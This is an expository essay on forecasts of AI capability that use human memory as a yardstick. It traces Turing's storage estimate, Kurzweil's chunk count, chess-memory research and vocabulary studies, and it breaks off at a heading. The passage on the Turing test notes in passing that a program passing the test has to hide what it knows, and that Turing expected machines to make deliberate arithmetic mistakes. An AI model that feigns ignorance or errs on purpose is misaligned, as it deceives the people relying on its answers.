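# Human memory and expertise as yardsticks in forecasts of AI capability

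## How a fact about human memory becomes a forecast about machines

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence rest on a human yardstick, a measured or estimated human quantity with which the forecaster compares a machine. One of the oldest yardsticks is memory. A forecaster estimates how much a person has stored, works out when computers will be able to store as much, and expects machines to match people at about that time. The inference has this general form:

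- People can do X with a memory of size M.
- Machines will have a memory of size M by year Y.
- So machines may do X around year Y.

X can be as narrow as playing chess at master level or as broad as everything an educated adult can do. The first premise comes from psychology and neuroscience, and the second from the economics of computer hardware. The conclusion also depends on an assumption about how memory and ability are related, which forecasters do not always state.

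Nobody can read M off a person directly, so a full forecast of this kind takes several steps:

1. Count what one expert knows in one field.
2. Extend the count to experts in other fields.
3. Scale it up to everything a person knows, and convert the total into bits, the unit of computer memory.
4. Find the year in which that much machine memory will be affordable.
5. Measure an actual machine in the same units, to check the comparison.

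Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology, took the first four steps in three short paragraphs of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that an expert has mastered about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, and he cited chess masters, Shakespeare's vocabulary and medical computer programs as evidence that the figure holds across fields. He supposed that professional knowledge might be as little as 1% of what a person knows, which gave a total of 10 million chunks. He allowed a million bits per chunk, or 10¹³ bits in all. He concluded from industry projections that $1,000 would buy that much computer memory by around 2018.

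Later sections examine those numbers one at a time. The terms "chunk" and "bit" need defining first, because they measure different things and the argument depends on converting one to the other.

### Chunks and the two kinds of memory

Someone who hears the letters *fbicbsibmirs* once and tries to repeat them will probably lose a few, because twelve unrelated letters are too many to remember. An American who notices that the string runs FBI, CBS, IBM, IRS has only four things to remember and can spell out each of them. Psychologists call each of the four a chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to recognise and recall as one unit. The example comes from Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), which defines a chunk as a set of items with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to whatever else the person has in mind.

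The example involves both short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the few items a person can hold in mind at once. Without rehearsal, they last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025). Long-term memory is what a person has learned and keeps for days to decades. The American in the example had the four acronyms there before the test began. According to Gobet and Jackson's *In Search of Templates*, the chunk itself is stored in long-term memory, and a label pointing to it takes up a single slot in short-term memory.

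Forecasts like Kurzweil's concern long-term memory. Finley writes that its capacity appears to be essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can take in over a lifetime. An experimenter therefore cannot measure it by filling it up. Short-term memory provides indirect evidence. Because it has few slots, the amount a person can repeat after a brief look gives a clue to how large that person's learned units are. Psychologists used this clue when they set out to count what chess masters know.

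Inferring what people know from how much they recall depends on an accurate estimate of the number of slots in memory. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, George Miller (1956) gave the famous estimate that immediate memory holds about seven items, though he suspected that the sevens he had noticed in several unrelated experiments were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan later gathered experiments designed to stop people from grouping or rehearsing items, and found a limit of three to five chunks, with an average of about four. If a person recalls 28 items, each chunk would contain four items if memory has seven slots, but seven items if it has four.

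Four is now the usual figure, but Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that elapsed time sets the limit and that no separate short-term memory exists. What counts as one unit also varies with the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two studies by Chen and Cowan that used single words and well-learned pairs of words. When the experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or two. When people could rehearse and had to recall the words in strict order, the number of words limited recall instead.

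### Bits

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. Picking one item out of 32 takes five such choices, or five bits, because each choice halves the number of items left: 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. In general, picking one of N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so every doubling of N adds one bit.

The formula gives different answers for the letter string depending on what the listener already knows. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries about 4.7 bits, so twelve letters carry about 56. If the listener instead knows 1,000 three-letter acronyms and expects four of them, each acronym carries about 10 bits and the whole string about 40.

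Miller at first expected short-term memory to hold a fixed number of bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, each worth 3.3 bits, which makes 23 bits in all. Words drawn from a list of 1,000 are worth about 10 bits each, so people should be able to repeat only two or three. When an experimenter named Hayes tested this, his subjects repeated about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), or 9 bits, and about five one-syllable words, or roughly 50 bits. The number of items fell by less than half while the information grew more than fivefold. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of chunks, and that this limit hardly depends on how many bits each chunk carries.

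Practice can raise the bits per chunk a good deal without raising the number of chunks a person can hold. Sidney Smith, another experimenter whose work Miller reports, practiced renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. He could already hold twelve of these new digits. With groups of three, those twelve stood for 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he could hear about 40 binary digits in a row and repeat them without error.

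Forecasters have no fixed rate for converting between chunks, in which psychologists count knowledge, and bits, in which engineers measure memory. Kurzweil took his figure of a million bits per chunk from his own experience of building software. Even the count of chunks is less certain than it looks. Miller pointed out that Hayes's five words could as well be called fifteen phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. He admitted that psychologists were "not very definite" about what makes something a chunk, though it seems obvious that people were recalling words.

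### Turing's forecast of 1950

The earliest well-known forecast of this type, which doesn't use chunks, is in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game he called the imitation game, later known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. Turing then asked how much storage a machine would need to play the game well.

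Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states it can be in, which amounts to measuring it in bits. His example was a stack of 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines and room for 30 digits on a line. The stack holds 150,000 digits, so it can be filled in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways and has a capacity of about half a million bits. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 bits, a third as much.

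Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he leaned towards the low end. Three years earlier, in a lecture on a computer he was designing, he had given a single figure of 10¹⁰. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity, and that most of it probably stored visual impressions. A machine could do without those, since the imitation game is played in text. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

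Turing greatly reduced the human figure before using it in his forecast. His 10⁹ is a tenth of his lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of his highest. He gave no calculation for the reduction and no source for the range.

Turing saw little difficulty on the machine side. A store of 10⁷ bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so capacity had to grow by a factor of 100. Speed was no obstacle either, because the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He therefore believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He openly presented this as conjecture, because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of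 research.

Turing never explained why he chose fifty years. He did not project the growth of storage, and the one calculation he attached to the date concerns labour. For him, the main obstacle was getting the right contents into the memory. He reported that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to 1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough to fill the store. Turing remarked drily that some quicker method seemed desirable, and went on to suggest building a simple "child" machine and educating it.

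### A necessary amount and a sufficient amount

Turing's caution about programming points to a distinction that later forecasters often blur. A quantity of memory M is *necessary* for an ability if no machine with less could have the ability, and *sufficient* if any machine with that much would have it. The year in which machines reach M is the earliest date for the ability if M is necessary, and the latest if M is sufficient. A forecast that machines will do X around year Y therefore needs both claims to be at least roughly true.

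If a person does X with a memory of size M, then M is enough for a system organised like a human being and filled by a human upbringing. This doesn't establish that a machine needs M to do X, or that M would be enough for it. A machine built differently might need far less, as a pocket calculator does for long multiplication. A machine with far more memory might do nothing of interest, for example if its disk is blank.

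A weaker and more defensible claim is that M is enough storage, so lack of memory will not hold the machine back. Turing made this kind of claim with his figure of 10⁹. He had argued separately, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, that a large store was necessary for "anything more than rather trivial operations". StorageMojo, a site about data storage, reproduces part of the lecture. Neither statement implies that a machine with enough storage could play the game.

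A store of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, and by the late 1990s the hard disk of an ordinary desktop computer held many times that. In June 1999, one year before the end of Turing's fifty-year forecast, the database researcher Jim Gray accepted the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. In the published lecture, *What Next?*, Gray (1999) judged that the field was still "some distance from passing the Turing Test". The storage Turing forecast had arrived without the ability he expected, so 10⁹ bits were not sufficient by themselves.

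Machines have since passed Turing's mark of 30%, the complement of his 70%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants, in which each interrogator talked to a person and a program side by side. When told to play a shy, slangy young person, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was taken for the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without a persona, the two models scored 36% and 38% overall, although both fell just short of 30% among the students.

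Turing's bar is rather low. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works from simple rules and needs only a small fraction of 10⁹ bits. Interrogators picked it as the human in 23% of games overall and in 27% of the games with online participants. With 73 games, 27% is not statistically distinguishable from 30%. The interrogators' questions also demanded little memory, since they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, so a program that has stored more than a person has to hide it. Turing had foreseen something similar, and expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

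The size of the models that have passed Turing's test doesn't settle whether his storage figure was right. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even at one bit each, they would fill about 400 times the storage Turing allowed. But the model's success shows only that this much storage was enough, given how Meta trained it. To find how much was necessary, someone would have to keep shrinking the model until no training method could make it pass.

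## Counting what a chess master has learned

Turing never showed how he arrived at his storage figure, but Kurzweil's 100,000 chunks can be traced to research on chess players that psychologists published in 1973. Chess suits such research because players have numerical ratings that measure their expertise. A position also consists of only a few kinds of piece on 64 squares, so an experimenter can score a player's memory of it piece by piece.

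The psychologists measured how many pieces players could put back from memory after a brief look at a board, and how the players grouped them. They then used a computer program to estimate how many groups a master must know. The measurements have held up fairly well, but the estimate depends heavily on the program.

### De Groot's recall task

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what chess masters do differently from weaker players when they choose a move. He found that masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but spent their time on better moves.

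De Groot's stronger and weaker players differed sharply on a memory test. He showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, removed it, and asked the player to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after 5 seconds or less. The weakest player, roughly class A in American ratings (a good club player, two grades below master), barely reached 50%.

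These positions had about 25 pieces, so the grandmaster was putting back 23 or 24 of them, far more than anyone can hold in mind as separate items. The masters' advantage seemed to lie in recognising arrangements that occur in real games, rather than in better memory overall, because they did no better than anyone else when de Groot's group scattered the same pieces over the board at random.

Chase and Simon (1973) reasoned in *Perception in Chess* that if a master remembers 20 or more pieces and has room for about five chunks in short-term memory, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. This was only an inference from totals, and nobody had yet found a way to tell where one chunk ended and the next began.

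The totals also include some guesswork. De Groot found that a person could get about 44% of the pieces right just by putting them where they usually stand in master games. His weakest player got 50% right, which isn't much higher.

### The two-second pause

William Chase and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested only three people: a master, a class A player and a beginner. They took twenty positions from published games. Ten came from around the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces left, and ten from around the 41st, with 12 to 15. They also made eight random boards by shuffling the pieces of real positions.

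In the memory task, a player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it without time pressure. On middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the class A player eight and the beginner four. On boards with randomly arranged pieces, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

The master recalled 16 pieces, far fewer than de Groot's masters had. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but this hardly helped him. He recalled 83% of the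 pieces in those games and 79% in the others.

Chase and Simon added a copying task to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The position now stayed in view, and the player copied it onto an empty board beside it, looking back as often as he liked, while a video camera recorded him. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, but when the player looked back between two pieces, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore took a pause of two seconds to mark the end of a chunk, and applied the same rule to the memory task, where the player could not look back at the position.

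The theory is that once a player has a chunk's label in short-term memory, he or she recalls its pieces a few tenths of a second apart, but takes about two seconds to move on to another label. A longer pause should therefore mark the start of a new chunk.

The two-second rule could have reflected only how fast people pick up chess pieces, so Chase and Simon tested it against the relations between the pieces. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they matched in colour or type. Pairs placed within two seconds shared many of these relations, while pairs separated by a longer pause looked much more like random pairs. How often each combination of relations occurred within a glance in the copying task also correlated at 0.89 with how often it occurred across short pauses in the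 memory task.

By this measure, the master's chunks were somewhat larger than the other players'. In middle-game positions his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner, and the differences shrank in later chunks. He also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3, which was surprising because, under the theory, everyone has the same number of slots. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or that he was correctly guessing some pieces from general knowledge. If Cowan's limit of about four chunks is right, 7.7 is too many for anyone, which suggests that the two-second rule split some of the master's real chunks and counted the parts separately.

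The experiment gives little evidence of how many chunks the master knew. He produced 77 groups of two or more pieces in 14 positions, and more than three-quarters of these were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, a castled king with its defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Chase and Simon concluded that he could manage with "a modest vocabulary" of variants on about half a dozen types. They added that a 1969 estimate of the vocabulary's size now looked somewhat too large.

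### How MAPP turned recall into a count

The famous number came from MAPP, the Memory-Aided Pattern Perceiver, a computer program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote to do the same recall task as the players. If a program recalls as much as a person does, the number of patterns stored in it is a possible estimate of the number the person has stored.

MAPP stored its patterns in a discrimination net, a branching series of tests. To recognize a white king castled on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the net might test for the king on g1, then for the pawn on g2, then for the other two pawns. Each answer leads down a different branch, and a stored pattern sits at the end of the branch. If the program encounters an arrangement that its tests cannot distinguish from another one, it adds a test and a new branch. The net therefore grows with experience, and its size is the number of patterns it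 stores.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *MAPP* describes how the program used the net:

1. A simplified model of eye movements picks out a conspicuous piece on the board.
2. The program sorts that piece and its neighbours through the net, to see whether they form a familiar pattern.
3. If they do, it puts a label for the pattern into a short-term memory with seven slots.
4. It repeats this for other conspicuous pieces until none remain or the slots are full.
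5. It then looks up each label in the net and places the pieces on the squares stored there.

Accounts of MAPP's performance differ slightly. Gobet puts its recall between that of class A players and masters, and says it placed the same groups of pieces as people did. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) puts it level with a class A player. Chessprogramming Wiki gives a recall rate of 73%. The master in the 1973 experiment scored 62% on the original positions, so the 73% is hard to reconcile with either description unless it refers to an easier set.

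MAPP fell short of a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a net would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to do as well as the best players.

The width of that range is easier to understand from a later program of the same family, CHREST. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, found that its recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns in its net:

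percentage recalled = a + b × log(number of patterns)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the program's scores. One would expect a curve of this shape if a learner picks up the most common patterns early, because each later pattern appears less often and so adds less to recall.

Using such a curve to estimate the number of patterns from recall magnifies errors. The master in the 1973 experiment scored 62% on one set of positions and 81% on another. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in patterns added 20 percentage points of recall, a program would need about nine times as many patterns to reach 81% as to reach 62% (10 to the power 19/20 is 8.9). The choice of score would then move the estimate by almost the whole width of Simon and Gilmartin's range.

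A program with four memory slots instead of seven needs larger patterns to put the same number of pieces back on the board. It also has to learn far more of them, because any particular arrangement of five pieces recurs less often than an arrangement of three.

### From a range to a single figure

Most people who cite this work give a single figure of 50,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon explain that this is a common way of reporting the range from 10,000 to 100,000. The figure is near the arithmetic midpoint of that range, and nobody measured it separately. People have also tended to state it with more certainty as they repeat it. Even Gobet and Simon describe an order-of-magnitude estimate in one place and write "at least" 50,000 in another.

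Kurzweil's forecast uses 100,000, the top of the range, which is twice the usual figure and ten times the lowest. That might be reasonable as a cautious upper limit on what a machine will need. It is not a typical value, although the computer scientist Raj Reddy and others have extended figures of this size from chess to experts in general.

Gobet reports two comparisons by Simon and Chase that made the range look plausible. A competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and learning that many patterns would take at least ten years, about as long as it takes to become a master.

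The comparison with words shows that human memory can hold this many learned items, which few would dispute. The ten years of practice do little to narrow the estimate. In the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so 100,000 chunks would take 800,000 seconds, or about 220 hours. Simon and Chase put the practice needed for a high level of expertise at around 10,000 hours. Even with a generous allowance for forgetting and repetition, that is enough time to learn 10,000 chunks, 100,000, or many more.

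### Holding's objection

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the count was much too high. Gobet and Simon report his argument that as few as 2,500 chunks, a twentieth of the usual figure, might explain the recall results.

The castled king shows how the saving would work. White's king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 mirrors Black's king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Either side can also have much the same formation on the other wing, with the king on b1 or b8. A player needs four chunks to store these formations by exact square and colour, but only one to store the relations between the pieces, something like "king sheltered by three pawns". The saving would be larger still if patterns could also shift across the board by a square or two.

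Holding wrongly expected to halve the count by letting one chunk serve for both White and Black. Gobet and Simon point out in a footnote that MAPP already stored identical White and Black patterns as one, so the original estimate included the halving, and all of the remaining reduction would have to come from location.

Chess itself gives a good reason to doubt that location can be dropped. A knight on c3 controls eight squares, but if it and the pawns beside it are moved two files to the left, it controls only four. The pieces are still arranged the same way relative to one another, but the group has a different use in the game. This doesn't establish that players remember patterns together with their location, which Gobet and Simon set out to test by experiment.

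### The mirror-image experiment

They needed positions in which the relations between pieces stayed the same while the squares changed, which mirror images provide. Reflecting a position from top to bottom in effect gives White's set-up to Black. Reflecting it from left to right keeps each side's pieces at its own end of the board but moves them to the other wing. Both reflections preserve every attack and defence, and apart from the rules on castling, the position is just as good for each player as before.

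If players store only relations between pieces, they should recall all versions equally well. If they store exact squares, left-to-right reflection should hurt recall most, because it puts the kings where they seldom stand. In a database of 10,500 games, White's king was on the king's side after 20 moves in 82% of cases and on the queen's side in 10%.

Gobet and Simon first ran the test on CHREST, a program that stored every pattern with its exact squares. It learned from several thousand positions from recent grandmaster games by looking at 20 random squares in each and adding any new patterns it found nearby. They tested it repeatedly as its net grew to 70,000 patterns. They then gave the test to 25 human players, who saw each position on a computer screen for five seconds. None appeared to notice how the experimenters had altered the positions.

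| | Normal or top-to-bottom mirror | Left-to-right or double mirror | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 points |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 points |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 points |
| CHREST, average of 14 nets | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 points |

Players at every skill level recalled less when positions were reflected left to right. Their average loss was 10.3 points, close to the program's. Top-to-bottom reflection had no reliable effect on the players and only a slight one on the program.

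Experiments by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma support the same conclusion. He assembled positions by taking one quarter of the board from each of four different games and keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these positions almost as well as real ones. When he moved all four quarters of a single position to the wrong places, recall dropped nearly to the level of random boards.

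Exact patterns alone could explain why the masters still recalled 63% of the pieces on the mirrored boards. Many of these patterns, such as a row of pawns, look the same or nearly the same after reflection, and CHREST, which had no general patterns, showed about the same drop in recall as the players. The masters may also have relied partly on general patterns. Gobet and Simon accept that masters have some, since every master understands a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, wherever it appears.

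CHREST does not match the players perfectly. Its loss from reflection stopped growing once its net held about 2,500 patterns, whereas the players' loss kept growing up to master level. The experiment included only five masters, too few to conclude much from this difference.

Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 chunks is "not excessive", which fairly describes what they had shown. They showed that players do store locations, which removed Holding's main reason for a much lower count. But they had not counted anyone's chunks, and the figure they defended was still the extrapolation from MAPP.

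### Larger chunks and template theory

Holding's other criticisms were more damaging. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a direct reply to Holding, Gobet and Simon (1998) reject most of his case but concede that the original theory made chunks too small and underestimated how fast masters can store new information in long-term memory.

The chunks were small partly because of the equipment. Players in 1973 used real pieces, often picked up several at a time, and could hold only so many in one hand. The master was also out of practice. When Gobet and Simon repeated the work on a computer, where players used a mouse, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged as many as seventeen pieces. In the mirror-image experiment, masters produced about four chunks per position, in line with the lower estimate of short-term memory, and the largest averaged ten pieces.

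The evidence on long-term memory came from attempts to make players forget positions. In the original theory, a player holds the labels of a few chunks in short-term memory and has no time to store anything new in long-term memory, so a distracting task should erase the position from memory. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it. Recall fell by only 6 to 8%, even when players spent the interval looking for the best move in a different position. Masters can also look at four or five boards in succession, for a few seconds each, and then reconstruct them all reasonably well. One player whom Gobet and Simon trained in a special memory technique managed up to nine boards, putting back as many as 160 pieces.

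Large chunks would explain these feats, since one label per board might be enough. But an exact arrangement of fifteen pieces hardly ever recurs from one game to another, so a master who relied on patterns of that size would need an enormous stock of them to have a good chance of recognising anything. Gobet notes that this would "seriously inflate" the estimated number of chunks.

Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, offers a solution. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of positions from a familiar opening, and slots for the details that vary from game to game. A master who recognises the opening recalls the core as a whole and fills the slots from the board in a second or less.

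A hypothetical template with three slots, each of which can take any of ten small patterns, covers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 positions. A player with only fixed chunks would need to learn all 1,000 separately, while a player with the template needs only the core and the thirty small patterns, many of which will also fit other templates.

Templates take much longer to learn than ordinary chunks, perhaps hours each. Gobet and Simon expect class A players to have few of them and masters to have several thousand. The theory doesn't give a single total comparable with the old one, because a template of a dozen pieces, with slots and links to plans and typical moves, counts as one item in memory, just as a pair of pawns does.

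The CHREST simulations don't give a natural stopping point either. CHREST's net reached 70,000 patterns, well inside the old range, but its recall was still rising along the logarithmic curve, so more patterns would have improved its score a little.

### Masters on random boards

Taken strictly, the theory that chess masters recall positions by recognizing stored patterns predicts that they should keep a small advantage on random boards. A player who knows tens of thousands of patterns should find a few of them by chance on a shuffled board, and more than a player who knows a thousand. Chase and Simon did not see this advantage in 1973, and textbooks presented their result as evidence that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is meaningless.

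Stronger players do recall random boards better. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random boards, mostly as a control. In 12 of them, the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's original experiment, which had three players. If skill made no difference, a result of at least 12 out of 13 would occur by chance less than twice in a thousand times.

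The effect is small, so individual experiments usually missed it. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, goes with recalling about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500 and class A players between 1800 and 2000. CHREST behaved similarly, and its recall of random boards rose slowly as its net grew, reaching 23%.

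This is some of the better evidence that masters have large stocks of specific patterns, since it is hard to see how a general understanding of strategy could help when the board has no strategy in it. But masters also know the geometry of the board better and may have ways of coping with odd positions, which could also explain the advantage. In *Knowledge is still power*, the Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists, describes the explanation of experts' memory as still under debate. An advantage of one piece is also far too coarse a measure to distinguish a stock of 30,000 patterns from one of 100,000.

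### What kind of number this is

The chess count is a model parameter, the size a discrimination net would need for a program's recall to match a master's. It depends on assumptions about the number of slots in short-term memory, what a pattern contains and which positions the program has to recall. The argument over location and the invention of templates both show that the number changes with these assumptions. The order of magnitude may well be right, but no experiment has produced a more precise figure.

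The count also leaves out much of what a master has learned. In both the original theory and its successor, the patterns serve as an index. Recognising one gives the player access to other knowledge, such as plausible moves, plans, and judgements about who stands better. According to Gobet, a player has to learn these too, along with the links that connect them to the patterns. The number of patterns therefore gives some idea of the scale of a master's knowledge, but not of how much knowledge is linked to each pattern.

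The count also doesn't measure how well someone plays. Recall and playing strength usually rise together. Chase and Simon's explanation was that a familiar pattern suggests a good move, the player imagines making it, and new patterns in the imagined position suggest further moves. Masters can play respectable games with little time to calculate, which fits the idea that much of their skill comes from recognizing patterns.

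In 1982 Holding and Robert Reynolds gave players of different strengths partly randomised positions. The stronger players remembered these no better after a few seconds, but they were better at searching for the best move. Gobet and Simon think this is consistent with the theory, because familiar patterns can emerge a few moves later even when the starting position has none. They may be right, but a recall test on the starting position, the kind of test behind the count, still did not detect the stronger players' advantage. Chess programs that search well can likewise play strongly without a master's stock of patterns.

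## Extending the count to experts in every field

The chess research produced a rough count for one game. To estimate how much memory human ability requires, a forecaster also needs a figure for doctors, engineers and everyone else. Simon and Chase hinted at one in 1973 by comparing a chess master's stock of patterns with an English speaker's vocabulary. In 1988 the computer scientist Raj Reddy turned the comparison into a general rule.

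### Reddy's 70,000

Reddy used his presidential address to the AAAI, then called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, to set out what he thought the field had learned in thirty years. The published version, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), includes the principle that an expert knows about 70,000 chunks. Reddy meant this to hold for experts in general, and he put it beside the principle that knowledge and search can partly replace each other.

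He had four kinds of evidence. Psychologists had estimated that chess masters know tens of thousands of patterns, and college graduates seemed to have vocabularies of a similar size. Expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge to solve problems in one field, kept growing as people added to them. The last was the ten-year rule, the observation that people need about ten years of intensive work to reach the top of a field. If experts in every field need about the same time to learn, they might also learn about the same amount.

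Reddy gave two inconsistent margins of error. One is 20,000 either way, or 50,000 to 90,000, which happens to be Miller's seven, plus or minus two, multiplied by 10,000. The other is a factor of two, or 35,000 to 140,000. The difference matters for testing the principle because the top of Simon and Gilmartin's range for chess, 100,000, falls only within the wider range. The bottom of their range, 10,000, falls outside both.

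### Kurzweil's 100,000

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that an expert masters about 100,000 chunks in "a variety of domains", and offered three cases. A world-class chess master knows about 100,000 board positions. Shakespeare used 29,000 words, but with close to 100,000 meanings. Work on medical expert systems indicates that a person can master about 100,000 concepts in a field. Kurzweil cites no source for any of these in the passage. Reddy had used the same kinds of evidence, plus the ten-year rule, but Kurzweil doesn't mention Reddy there.

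The chess case misdescribes Simon and Gilmartin's estimate, which was for small groups of pieces. A single position contains several such groups. The error doesn't change the total of 100,000, but it does affect how much information each item should contain, which matters when converting chunks into bits.

The other two cases depend on what counts as a word and what counts as a concept.

### How many words people know

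Language researchers find it hard to say how many words people know because "word" has several reasonable definitions, according to Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) in *How Many Words Do We Know?*. *Help*, *helps*, *helped* and *helpless* are four word forms. The first three belong to a single lemma, the uninflected word a dictionary would list, and *helpless* is a second lemma. All four belong to one word family because they share a base.

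Brysbaert and colleagues compiled a list of 61,800 English lemmas and tested more than 220,000 people online. Each participant saw 67 of the words mixed with 33 invented ones and marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the proportion of invented words each person marked from the proportion of real words they marked. The typical 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 68% of the list, or about 42,000 lemmas, and the middle 90% of people that age knew between about 27,000 and 52,000.

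Those 42,000 lemmas come from only 11,100 word families, but they amount to about 71,400 word forms when inflections are included. Reddy's figure is almost exactly right for a young adult's vocabulary if *help* and *helps* count as separate words, and more than six times too high if each family counts once.

Earlier estimates for English-speaking adults, mostly university students, ran from 9,800 to 215,000 words. The highest dates from 1946, when Hartmann took 50 words at regular intervals from an unabridged dictionary with 400,000 entries. His students could define 26.9 of them on average, so he assumed they knew the same proportion of the whole dictionary. The lowest comes from a study that counted base words and asked people to explain each one. An earlier study tested the same words on slightly older participants but only asked whether they knew them, and its estimate was 17,200.

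More recent tests in other languages have not settled on a common total either. Fokin, Płużyczka and Golovin (2025), in *The Polish vocabulary size test*, report an average of 75,125 words for native speakers. They converted people's answers into words on a scale that stops at 140,000, the number of words they assumed Polish to have. The Catalan study *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* gives about 22,000 words at the age of 18. Brysbaert and colleagues also mention a German study with a longer list than theirs and a larger result. Setting the totals beside the lists shows a pattern:

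| Test | Words on the list or scale | Words known | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, 18-year-olds | 40,777 | about 22,000 | about 56% |
| English, 20-year-olds | 61,800 | 42,000 | 68% |
| German, adults | 117,000 | 73,000 | 62% |
| Polish, native speakers | 140,000 | 75,125 | 54% |
| English, students in 1946 | 400,000 | 215,000 | 54% |

The totals differ by a factor of ten, while the share known stays between 54% and 68%. People seem to know somewhat more than half of whatever list a researcher considers reasonable. Part of the difference in totals is real, since German writes many compounds as single words and so has more words to know. The share can also be lower. In the study that gave 17,200, people knew only about a third of the 54,000 base words, many of them rare. Brysbaert and colleagues doubt that a longer list would have raised their own total much, because the words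 they left out are mostly specialist terms. Still, a total that varies this much with the list is weak evidence for a constant of 70,000.

These tests also do not measure chunks in the sense used for chess, where players have to put the pieces back from memory. To mark a word as known, a person may need only a feeling that it exists. People can use fewer than half the words they recognise, so the typical 20-year-old would be able to use fewer than 21,000 lemmas.

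Shakespeare's 29,000 is a count of the words he used, so he must have understood many more. But the figure may include inflected forms, in which case it corresponds to about 17,000 lemmas. Kurzweil reached 100,000 by counting meanings instead of words, at an average of 3.4 per word. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of English words have more than one clearly separate meaning, as *second* does. By that standard, 29,000 words would have little more than 30,000 meanings. The remaining 70,000 would have to be finer distinctions in meaning, and how many of those a dictionary lists is largely up to its editors.

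It is also unclear how vocabulary relates to expertise, since practically every adult knows tens of thousands of words, including adults who are not experts in anything. Everybody may be an expert in speaking their own language, in which case the comparison is fair. But a chess master has a vocabulary as well as a stock of chess patterns, so their memory holds the sum of the two.

### What the expert systems contained

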